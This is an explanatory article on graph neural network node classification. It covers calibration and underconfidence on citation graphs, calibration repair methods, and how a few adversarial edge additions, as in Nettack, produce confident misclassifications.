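# Overconfident graph neural networks, adversarial attack, and the propagation of uncertainty over graphs

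## Node classification, confidence and attacks: the basic terms

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that operates on graphs. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, with links between some pairs of them, called edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. In a payment network, the nodes might be accounts and the edges transfers. A GNN computes a vector for each node, called its representation, from the node's own data and the representations of its neighbours. These representations are often used to sort the nodes into classes, such as the topic of a paper or whether an account is fraudulent.

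Information from neighbours usually improves classification, but it can also let an attacker change a node's predicted class by adding or deleting edges around it, without altering the node's own data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections with several high-credit customers to evade the fraud detector. After such an attack, the GNN may assign a high probability to the wrong class. One proposed remedy is to send a measure of reliability, such as a variance, along the edges with each representation, so that doubtful information counts for less or at least shows up as uncertainty in the output. Whether this helps depends largely on the goal.

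### A graph with few labels

Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe that node alone. For a paper, these typically record which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in the text. The features of all N nodes form a matrix X with one row per node. The edges form an N-by-N adjacency matrix A, whose entry for nodes i and j is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise.

In semi-supervised node classification, only a few nodes have known labels, and the model predicts the rest. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class, which is 140 of the 2,708 papers in the citation graph Cora. Training also used the features and citations of the other papers, but not their labels. This is the transductive setting, in which the model trains and predicts on the same graph. In the inductive setting, the trained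 model classifies nodes in graphs that were not used in training.

### One graph convolution layer

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is a common undefended baseline in attack experiments. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ contains the representations at layer $l$, one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is X. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, so that the sum includes the node's own representation. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ contains each node's number of links, including the self-link. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights shared by all nodes, and σ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

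The formula is easier to read for one node at a time:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

The sum runs over node i and its neighbours, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their link counts, including a link from each node to itself. This is the message-passing step, in which each node collects its neighbours' representations and combines them. A paper with three neighbours has $d_i = 4$, so its own representation gets weight 1/4. A neighbour with 99 links gets 1/√(4·100), or 0.05, while a neighbour with no other link gets 1/√(4·2), about 0.35, which is more than the paper's own weight. The weights need not add up to one, so the weighted sum is only roughly an average.

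Those weights depend only on link counts, so they don't reflect how trustworthy a neighbour's representation is. Each edge carries a single vector. A model of this kind is called a point-estimate model.

Kipf and Welling's standard network stacks two such layers. Each layer reaches one step further, so a node's predicted class depends on its neighbours and their neighbours, and an edge two steps away can affect the prediction.

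### Homophily and the citation graphs

Mixing in information from neighbours helps when neighbouring nodes tend to belong to the same class, a property known as homophily. In *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020) measure homophily as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class, and they vary this share in synthetic graphs. When the share was 0.7, a GCN reached 85% accuracy, compared with 72% for a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that ignores the edges. At 0.1, the GCN's accuracy fell to 37%, while the perceptron's was 75%.

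Most of the experiments on attack and uncertainty use three citation graphs with strong homophily. Cora contains papers on machine-learning topics, Citeseer contains scientific articles from several research areas, and PubMed contains biomedical publications, according to *A Sparse Low-Rank Biclique Decomposition for Graphs* (2026). The sizes and accuracies below come from Kipf and Welling, and the homophily ratios come from Zhu and colleagues.

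| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Homophily ratio | GCN accuracy | Accuracy without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 0.81 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 0.74 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 0.80 | 79.0% | 71.4% |

These graphs are small and sparse. A paper in Cora has four neighbours on average, so adding one edge greatly changes the information a typical node receives.

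Some researchers also question whether they are good tests. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the field's benchmarks, argue that citation links are natural to record but need not predict a paper's category, which the text may reveal better. PubMed is the clearest case. With 20 labels per class, its edges add less than eight points, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which trained on about half of all nodes, the GCN led the perceptron by less than one point. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, compared results from 885 papers and also found no benefit from graph methods over plain perceptrons on PubMed. A model may therefore withstand edge attacks on PubMed partly because it has little need for the edges.

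### Confidence, margin and calibration

The last layer produces one score per class for each node. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the predicted class. Confidence therefore depends on the size of the logits as well as their order, and training can produce logits that are in the right order but too large or too small.

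The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses two versions, one computed from the logits and one from the probabilities. In the example, the logit margin is +1 if the true class has logit 2. If the true class has logit 1, the margin is −1 and the prediction is wrong. The confidence is 0.67 in both cases. Computing a margin requires the true label, so researchers and attackers use it, while the user of a deployed model sees the confidence. A confident error is a prediction with high confidence and a negative margin.

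A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

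$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 80 of them are right. The gap between their confidence and accuracy is 0.1. If they are the only predictions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.1, but if they are 100 out of 1,000, they add only 0.01 to the ECE.

The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the error, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that GNNs are often underconfident on unattacked graphs. Because the ECE is an average, it changes by only about 0.01 if ten nodes in a test set of 1,000 become confidently wrong. That change is easy to overlook, even when those ten nodes were the attacker's only targets.

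### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and relevant data could reduce it. *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with two nodes. One is uncertain mainly because it is linked to a node of another class. This uncertainty is aleatoric because the evidence conflicts, and labelling more nodes would not change that. The other is uncertain because no node near it has a label. This uncertainty is epistemic, and labelling a nearby node would reduce it.

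A single softmax output cannot separate the two. A common way to do so needs several probability vectors for the same node, for example from several separately trained copies of a model. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, set out the standard decomposition, which uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability vector is:

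$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p])}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{the remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose there are two classes and two copies of the model. If both copies give each class probability 0.5, their predictions match and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one copy gives the first class probability 1 and the other gives the second class probability 1, all the uncertainty is epistemic. The average probability is 0.5 for each class in both cases, so the total uncertainty is the same and the averaged confidence alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

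On graphs, the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less settled than the definitions suggest. The disputed case is a node whose neighbours point to conflicting classes, which an attacker tends to create. In *Graph Posterior Network*, Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) take as an axiom that such a node should have higher aleatoric uncertainty. Meneghini and colleagues point out that a later variant of the same model allows such conflict to be counted as epistemic. So when an attacker links a node to members of another class, one method may report higher aleatoric uncertainty and another higher epistemic uncertainty. A report that "epistemic uncertainty rose under attack" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

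### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial attack replaces the graph with an altered one in order to cause wrong predictions. The attacker may add or delete edges, change features, or insert new nodes. A budget Δ caps the changes. For edges and features, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, write it as

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| \le \Delta$$

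where A′ and X′ belong to the altered graph. With yes-or-no features, this simply counts the changes. Even a budget of one edge is sometimes enough to flip a label.

An evasion attack happens after training, when the model is fixed and the attacker changes the graph on which it makes predictions. A poisoning attack happens before training, so the model learns from the altered graph and its weights change. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to anticipate the effect of training.

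Attacks also differ in scope. A targeted attack, which some papers call local, aims at chosen nodes. It is direct if the attacker alters the target's own edges or features, and an influencer attack if the attacker can alter only other nodes. A global or untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. The meaning of a percentage budget depends on the scope. Mujkanovic and colleagues give results for global evasion attacks that may change 5% of the graph's edges, which would be about 270 edges on a graph the size of Cora. They also give results for local attacks with a budget of 100% of the target node's edges, which allows only four changes if the target has four edges.

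The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has access to everything, including the model's weights. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights, and trains a substitute model to develop the attack. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the labels and can at most query the model and read its outputs.

Defences can be tested with transfer attacks or adaptive attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on one model, often an undefended GCN, and applies it unchanged to another. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, suppose a defence deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. An attack computed on an undefended GCN may spend most of its budget adding such edges, which the defence then removes, so the defence looks excellent. An adaptive attacker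 would add only edges that the defence keeps. Surviving a transfer attack is therefore evidence that a defence works against an attacker with limited knowledge, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work against someone who has studied it.

### Three claims about what uncertainty can do

People who propose that GNNs should carry uncertainty from node to node have had three different benefits in mind.

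One possible benefit of modelling uncertainty is higher accuracy under attack, meaning that more predicted labels stay correct. This is plausible because a model that has a variance for each representation can give less weight to the uncertain ones. If the attacker's additions are among those, they do less harm. RGCN, a defence that replaces the representation vectors with Gaussian distributions, works this way.

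Another is honest confidence under attack, which means that the labels may go wrong but the confidence falls when they do, so that a person can take over the doubtful cases. Guo and colleagues describe the same arrangement in medicine, where a case should pass to human doctors when the diagnostic network's confidence is low. This requires confidence to be lower on wrong predictions than on right ones, which a low ECE does not guarantee. A model that gives every node a confidence of 0.4 and is right 40% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet nobody could use its confidence to decide which cases to check.

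The last is a provable bound, or certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a prediction, or alters it with more than a stated probability. Experiments cannot supply such a proof. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain that an attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, since a stronger attack might do more damage, while a certificate typically gives a lower bound.

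Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A defended model might classify 90 of 100 nodes correctly under attack but assign a confidence of 0.99 to the ten it gets wrong. Another might misclassify half the nodes but flag nearly all of those errors. A model with a perfect certificate can also be of little use. The perceptron that ignores the edges has a perfect certificate against every possible edge change, because its predictions don't depend on them, but its accuracy on Cora is 55%.

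## What measurements on unattacked graphs show about confidence

*Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro, 2019) found that GNNs can be miscalibrated and that the usual repairs do not always work. Later studies found that, on the standard graphs and without any attack, GNNs are mostly underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence suggests. Modern image classifiers, by contrast, tend to be overconfident, as Guo and colleagues showed in 2017.

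### Underconfidence on the standard graphs

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of the predictions in each confidence bin against their average confidence, so a bin above the diagonal is underconfident and a bin below it is overconfident. *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the 2024 survey's) presents these diagrams for the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It covers Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and CoraFull, a larger citation graph with 70 classes.

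With 20 labels per class, accuracy exceeded confidence in most bins on all four graphs. The GCN's ECE was 13.5% on Cora, 12.5% on Citeseer, 5.9% on PubMed and 19.9% on CoraFull, and the GAT's was higher on each. Many correct predictions had low confidence, so a user who acted only on confident predictions would have discarded many of them.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, repeated the exercise on more graphs, with 15% of the nodes labelled, and trained an image classifier for comparison. The image classifier was overconfident. The GNNs were generally underconfident, except on Physics, a graph of co-authorship among physicists, where they were well calibrated with no clear bias either way. These are the ECE values before any repair, averaged over 75 runs:

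| Graph | Type | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | citation | 13.0% | 23.3% |
| Citeseer | citation | 10.7% | 22.9% |
| PubMed | citation | 7.2% | 12.3% |
| CoraFull | citation | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Computers | products bought together | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Photo | products bought together | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| CS | co-authorship | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Physics | co-authorship | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The gap is large mainly on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, the three graphs that most attack experiments use.

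These values depend heavily on how the model was trained. In *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a GCN on Cora that reached 81.4% accuracy with an ECE of 23.5%. Wang and colleagues' GCN, trained with the same number of labels, had almost the same accuracy (81.6%) but an ECE ten points lower. The ECE on CoraFull varies even more, from 6.5% in the table to 19.9% in the 2021 experiments and 32.9% in *HoTS* (Tae, Hwang and Lee, 2026), which pools GCN and GAT results. A single ECE value is therefore weak evidence about how well calibrated GNNs are in general.

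The direction of the error is more consistent. Liu and colleagues tested five architectures on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with the settings recommended in the original papers, and all five were underconfident on all three graphs. The most extreme case was SGC, a GCN without the nonlinear function between layers, which reached 72.5% accuracy on Citeseer with an ECE of 53.6%. That implies an average confidence of about 19%, close to the 16.7% that would result from spreading the probability evenly over Citeseer's six classes.

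### Which nodes have unreliable confidence

Hsu and colleagues identified five factors that influence calibration. One is the general tendency towards underconfidence. Another is that the entropy of the predicted probabilities varies more between nodes in a graph than between images in an image classifier, which suggests that one correction for all nodes may be too crude. A third is distance to the training nodes, since labelled nodes and their direct neighbours tend to be better calibrated than nodes farther away.

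The remaining two compare a node with its neighbours. Nodes that are less confident than their neighbours on average tend to have worse calibration. So do nodes whose neighbours have different predicted labels. For a node with $n_a$ neighbours that share its predicted label and $n_d$ that do not, the measure of agreement is

$$\log\left(\frac{n_a+1}{n_d+1}\right)$$

A node with four agreeing neighbours scores 1.6, and a node with one agreeing and three disagreeing neighbours scores −0.7. Calibration error drops markedly as the score rises.

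This measure of error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Liu and colleagues grouped nodes by the share of neighbours that truly belong to the same class and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group. The model was underconfident on nodes with a high share and overconfident on nodes with a low share. A model can therefore be underconfident on average but overconfident on nodes with many neighbours from other classes. An attacker who adds edges between classes creates more of these nodes.

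### Width, depth, density and training time

Liu and colleagues also varied the models and the graphs. Wider layers lowered the ECE up to a point, after which it levelled off or rose slightly, while accuracy barely changed. With added depth, the ECE fell from two layers to three, rose until five or six, and then fell again. The second fall is not a real improvement, because accuracy collapsed too. With many layers, repeated mixing makes all nodes' representations alike, a problem known as oversmoothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model then outputs how common each class was in training, which is well calibrated but of little use for classifying nodes.

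To test the effect of graph density, they deleted edges at random, in proportions ranging from none to all. The GAT had a lower ECE than the GCN at every level on Cora and Citeseer, but the GCN was sometimes better on PubMed, the sparsest of the three. They tentatively suggest that learned neighbour weights help calibration only when there are enough edges.

Training time affected both the size and the direction of the calibration error. A four-layer GCN on Cora was still underconfident when its accuracy stabilized after about 150 passes over the training data. Its calibration was best between 200 and 300 passes, as it shifted from underconfidence to overconfidence. By 400 passes it was clearly overconfident, with an ECE of 7.8%, though its accuracy had hardly changed. Stopping training early, as is usual, therefore accounts for some of the underconfidence. A slightly stronger weight decay,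 the penalty that keeps a network's weights small, prevented the later drift into overconfidence.

### The final layer and its weight decay

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, build a theory of underconfidence on weight decay. Let $w_i$ be the final layer's weights for class $i$, $h$ the representation that enters this layer, $s_i$ the predicted probability of the class, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ gives

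$$w_i' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i - \eta\,(s_i-y_i)\,h$$

The first term shrinks the weights. This has the same effect as dividing the logits they produce by $\tau = 1/(1-\eta\lambda)$, which is slightly above 1, so it lowers confidence. The second term fits the labels.

A single step has a minute effect. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, which Huang and colleagues used on Citeseer, $\tau$ is 1.000005. The balance that the two terms reach by the end of training is more informative:

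$$w_i^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\sum_{u \in \text{class } i}(1-s_{u,i})\,h_u \;-\!\!\sum_{v \notin \text{class } i}s_{v,i}\,h_v\right)$$

Each $w_i^*$ adds up the representations of the training nodes in its class and subtracts those of other training nodes, so it acts as a prototype of the class. Halving $\lambda$ does not simply double the weights, because the probabilities on the right also depend on the weights. But Huang and colleagues prove that, with the representations held fixed, lowering $\lambda$ never brings the prototypes closer together on average. Prototypes farther apart give larger differences between logits, and so higher confidence.

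The SCAR method lowers the weight decay of the final layer only. After training, it also moves each test node's representation slightly towards the prototype of its predicted class, and moves nodes with no labelled neighbour further. With 20 labels per class, SCAR reduced the GCN's ECE from 13.5% to 3.4% on Cora and from 19.9% to 7.0% on CoraFull. Accuracy stayed about the same on Cora, at 82.0% against 81.5%, and rose by two points on CoraFull. Lowering the weight decay of every layer calibrated the Cora model less well and reduced accuracy.

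The experiments support the claim that final-layer weight decay controls confidence, and the drift that Liu and colleagues saw in long training is consistent with it. The theory is less convincing as an explanation of why GNNs differ from image classifiers. The argument about weight decay does not use the graph's edges, so it should apply to any softmax classifier, yet image networks trained with weight decay are often overconfident.

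### Where overconfidence does appear

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used for training and the data the model meets later, is the clearest case. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives when it happens for a simplified GNN: a linear classifier on averaged neighbour features, with two equally common classes and Gaussian noise. The model starts out calibrated on a source graph with homophily $h_s$ and then meets a target graph with homophily $h_t$. A prediction with logit $t$ has confidence $\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, but it is correct with probability $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where

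$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}$$

and $\rho$ measures how well the features separate the classes relative to their noise. The model is overconfident when $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident when it is above 1. Suppose $\rho = 1$ and homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.28, and predictions with 90% confidence are right only 65% of the time. If homophily rises to 0.9 instead, $\kappa$ is about 1.6, and the same predictions are right 97% of the time. Extra feature noise, in this model, can only push towards overconfidence.

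Bahi tested the noise prediction on five real graphs, using logistic regression on precomputed neighbourhood features in place of a full GNN. As the noise grew, confidence rose relative to accuracy on all five. On roman-empire, a graph with 18 classes and very low homophily, average confidence went from 7 percentage points below accuracy to 57 above it. On the questions graph, where the model was 97% accurate, the gap barely changed.

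Huang and colleagues tested an ordinary, underconfident GCN on a version of Cora with randomly redrawn edges, and its ECE fell from 13.5% to about 7% because its accuracy dropped towards its low confidence. Underconfidence on clean data can therefore hide the damage from a shift, and a falling ECE is no evidence of good behaviour unless accuracy holds up.

Every prediction is wrong for a node whose class was absent from training, yet a softmax model with K classes must still give its top class a probability of at least 1/K. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues attributes false confidence under distribution shift to the softmax output, which does not separate out epistemic uncertainty.

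The evidence is mixed for heterophilic graphs, in which edges mostly join nodes of different classes. Tae and colleagues report ECE values of 19% to 22% on Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, three small graphs of web pages, but do not say whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. Some of that error is probably noise, since Texas has only 183 nodes and a 70% test set leaves an average of fewer than nine in each of the 15 bins. On two larger heterophilic graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, SCAR roughly halved the GCN's ECE on one and cut it by more than a third on the other. Since SCAR works by raising confidence, those models were presumably underconfident too.

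In the 2021 measurements by Wang and colleagues, the models were underconfident even at 20 labels per class, the lowest rate tried, which suggests that scarce labels do not cause overconfidence. More labels usually reduced the calibration error. The GCN's ECE on Cora fell from 13.5% at 20 labels per class to 9.4% at 60. CoraFull was an exception, with an increase from 19.9% to 23.4%.

### How the repairs work

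Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T below 1 raises confidence and a T above 1 lowers it. Practitioners choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the validation nodes' true labels.

A single temperature applies equally to all nodes, so graph-specific methods compute a separate $T_i$ for each node. CaGCN, from the 2021 paper, feeds the classifier's logits into a second GCN that outputs the temperatures. CaGCN assumes that neighbouring nodes should have similar confidence once a model is calibrated, and it uses message passing to produce that similarity. The training objective also rewards a wide gap between the top two probabilities when a prediction is right and a narrow gap when it is wrong.

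GATS, from Hsu and colleagues, builds the five factors into a formula:

$$T_i = T_0 + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softplus}\Bigl(\omega\,\delta_i + \sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_j\,\tau_j^{h}\Bigr)$$

$T_0$ corrects the general bias, and $\delta_i$ is the node's confidence minus its neighbours' average. Each $\tau_j^h$ is a contribution computed from the logits of node j, which is node i or one of its neighbours. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger for neighbours with similar logits, and $\gamma_j$ adjusts for labelled nodes and their neighbours. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, keeps the result positive, and the average runs over H = 8 parallel versions of the sum.

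DCGC works on the graph instead. It learns new edge weights that make the graph more homophilic and passes the result to an existing calibrator. GETS combines several temperature-producing networks, called experts, that receive different inputs. Huang and colleagues compared these methods on a GCN with 20 labels per class, using GATS as the calibrator for DCGC:

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | CoraFull |
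|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 13.47% | 12.48% | 5.86% | 19.86% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.88% | 6.41% | 5.41% | 10.31% |
| CaGCN | 4.01% | 5.95% | 4.05% | 7.76% |
| GATS | 3.96% | 7.26% | 4.01% | 7.39% |
| DCGC | 3.91% | 6.24% | 3.95% | 7.36% |
| GETS | 3.83% | 6.72% | 3.93% | 7.01% |
| SCAR | 3.35% | 3.43% | 3.81% | 6.96% |

Most of the gain on Cora and Citeseer comes from the single temperature. The wider comparison by Tae and colleagues, on 18 graphs, suggests the same. The average ECE was 11.4% without correction, 6.0% with temperature scaling, 5.4% with CaGCN and 6.3% with GETS. GETS, the most elaborate of these methods, therefore did worse than temperature scaling, which fits a single number.

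The paper's own method, HoTS, reached 4.8% with three learned parameters. It raises the temperature of a node that has a sharply peaked prediction but little estimated support from its neighbours. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the support, when there are only two classes, a node whose neighbours are all in the opposite class gets the same correction as one whose neighbours are all in its own.

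All these methods need labeled nodes that are representative of the nodes they will be applied to. In Bahi's tests with added feature noise, a temperature fitted before the shift made calibration worse on roman-empire, where the ECE rose from 14.5% to 20.6%. It improved calibration on the other four graphs, but on three of them the calibration error was still at least three times that of a temperature fitted to labels from the shifted data. Bahi's own method, which estimates accuracy after the shift without labels, gave worse calibration than no correction on all five graphs.

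### Why a temperature cannot change a label

Take any two classes a and b for node i. If $z_a > z_b$ and $T_i > 0$, then

$$\frac{z_a}{T_i} > \frac{z_b}{T_i}$$

and since the softmax preserves order, class a still has the higher probability. The comparison is always between classes of the same node, so it makes no difference whether every node has its own temperature. Temperature scaling, CaGCN, GATS, GETS and HoTS therefore leave every label as it was. The argument covers DCGC only if the reweighted graph goes to the calibrator and not to the classifier. It does not cover SCAR's change to weight decay, which produces a different classifier.

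Temperature scaling also leaves predictions unchanged on an attacked graph. Suppose an attack has left a node with logits 1, 2 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The model predicts the second class with confidence 0.67. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.51, but the prediction is still wrong. On any fixed attacked graph, a classifier has the same accuracy with and without its temperatures, so this kind of calibration cannot provide the first of the three benefits, correct labels under attack.

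Calibration can change which predictions a user trusts. If people review every prediction with confidence below 0.6, the node in the example now goes to a reviewer. Such changes matter most when the threshold is fixed. If people instead review a fixed share of nodes, starting with the least confident, only the order of the nodes matters, and calibration barely improves it. In the experiments of Tae and colleagues, the underconfident models already ranked their predictions nearly as well as the calibrated ones. Setting aside the least confident 30% of nodes raised accuracy on the rest from 67.4% to 73.6% with the original confidence, to 73.7% after temperature scaling and to 73.8% with HoTS.

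A good average on clean data also doesn't show whether confidence is reliable at the nodes that an attacker selects and alters. The validation nodes come from the unaltered graph, and the studies of shift change features or edges at random, whereas an attacker looks for the few changes that do the most harm at a chosen node. Bahi's proof that one temperature is enough assumes a shift that affects all nodes equally, which a targeted attack does not. The experiment closest to a targeted attack is a synthetic test in which Bahi added strong feature noise to a random half of the nodes. Node-specific temperatures based on signals such as neighbour agreement and sensitivity to small edge changes made errors only marginally easier to detect, and temperatures computed from the logits alone did about as well.

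## How a few changed edges produce confident errors

A small calculation shows how an attacker can use two well-chosen edges to turn a correct, confident prediction into a wrong one that is almost as confident.

### A node with two neighbours

Suppose a node of class A has two neighbours in a graph with two classes, A and B, and each message is a single number, the score for A minus the score for B. The node's own representation and its two neighbours each contribute +2, and the model takes the plain mean, which is 2. With two classes, the softmax turns a score difference $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for class A, which is 0.88 here.

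An attacker then links the node to two others that strongly resemble class B and send −6 each. The new mean is

$$\frac{2+2+2-6-6}{5}=-1.2$$

and the model predicts B with confidence 0.77. The node's own features are the same as before, and so are the messages from its two original neighbours.

If the node has 20 neighbours that all send +2, the same two additions lower the mean only to about 1.3, and the model still predicts A with confidence 0.79. The table shows what happens to both nodes as the attacker adds more edges.

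| Added edges | Prediction with 2 original neighbours | Prediction with 20 original neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, 0.88 | A, 0.88 |
| 1 | tie, 0.50 | A, 0.84 |
| 2 | B, 0.77 | A, 0.79 |
| 3 | B, 0.88 | A, 0.73 |
| 8 | B, 0.98 | B, 0.55 |

In general, if $n$ original messages have the value $a$ and $k$ added ones have the value $-b$, the mean is $(na-kb)/(n+k)$, and the label flips once $k$ exceeds $na/b$. With these numbers, the attacker must add more than a third as many messages as the node already has, which takes two edges for the first node and eight for the second.

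A real GCN weights each message by link counts, so the arithmetic differs somewhat. Each new edge also raises the target's link count, which reduces the weight of every message the target already receives.

### Why a mean gives way

Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of data points that someone must corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far. One sufficiently extreme value can move the mean of $n$ points by any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The best possible breakdown point is about 0.5. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) applies this idea to GNNs by treating each added edge as an extra data point in the neighbourhood's average.

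A median has a breakdown point of about 0.5. In the example, the median of 2, 2, 2, −6 and −6 is still 2, so the model still predicts A with confidence 0.88. With four added edges, though, the attacker's messages are in the majority, the median drops to −6, and the model predicts B with confidence 0.998. The mean of the same seven messages would give B a confidence of only 0.93.

The breakdown point assumes that corrupted values can be as extreme as the attacker likes. An attacker who only adds edges has to use nodes already in the graph, which limits how extreme the messages can be, but this may not help much. Geisler and colleagues plotted the messages that reached one node during a Nettack attack (described in the next part). Outliers making up about 25% of the messages were enough to push the average outside the region that the clean messages enclosed.

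Their remedy, the Soft Medoid, gives more weight to messages that lie close to the others. It works less well for nodes with few neighbours, because genuine messages are hard to tell from outliers when there are only a handful, and a few added edges soon outnumber the original ones. They therefore combined it with graph diffusion, which connects each node to more of the nodes around it. The most robust version reached 77.0% accuracy on the unattacked Cora-ML graph, which is related to Cora, compared with 83.5% for the same network with ordinary aggregation.

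They also found that adding a few outliers does more damage than deleting the same number of good edges. In the example, if the attacker deletes the edges to both original neighbours, the node's own +2 remains, so the prediction does not change at all.

Another weakness of a point-estimate model is that its messages don't indicate how reliable they are. A neighbour might send −6 because dozens of labelled papers around it belong to class B, or because of one unusual word in its text. The receiving node gets the same number in both cases, so the model cannot discount the second. Adding a variance to each message could separate these cases, but it would not expose every attack. The attacker may link the target to genuine, well-understood members of class B. Their messages describe them accurately, but the false edge makes the model treat their class as evidence about the target's.

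### Nettack

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an algorithm that exploits this weakness and remains a standard test. Attacks on image classifiers had mostly used gradients to change each pixel slightly in the most harmful direction. An edge can't be changed slightly, because it is either present or absent. Retraining also made graphs harder to attack, because in the transductive setting the model may learn from the altered graph.

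Nettack avoids both problems by attacking a simpler model, known as a surrogate. If one removes the nonlinear function from a two-layer GCN, its logits become $\hat A^2XW$, where $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with self-links and the GCN's link-count weights, and the two weight matrices merge into one matrix $W$. The attacker trains this surrogate on the clean graph and keeps $W$ fixed. For a target node $v$ with original class $c_{\text{old}}$, the attack then tries to maximize

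$$\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\bigl[\hat A^2XW\bigr]_{v,c}-\bigl[\hat A^2XW\bigr]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. At each step, Nettack computes this quantity for every permitted change of one edge or one feature, makes the change that raises it most, and repeats until the budget runs out. Changing one edge alters few entries of $\hat A^2$, so the exact effect is cheap to compute. Zügner and colleagues compared these exact effects with gradients and found that the gradients sometimes had the wrong sign.

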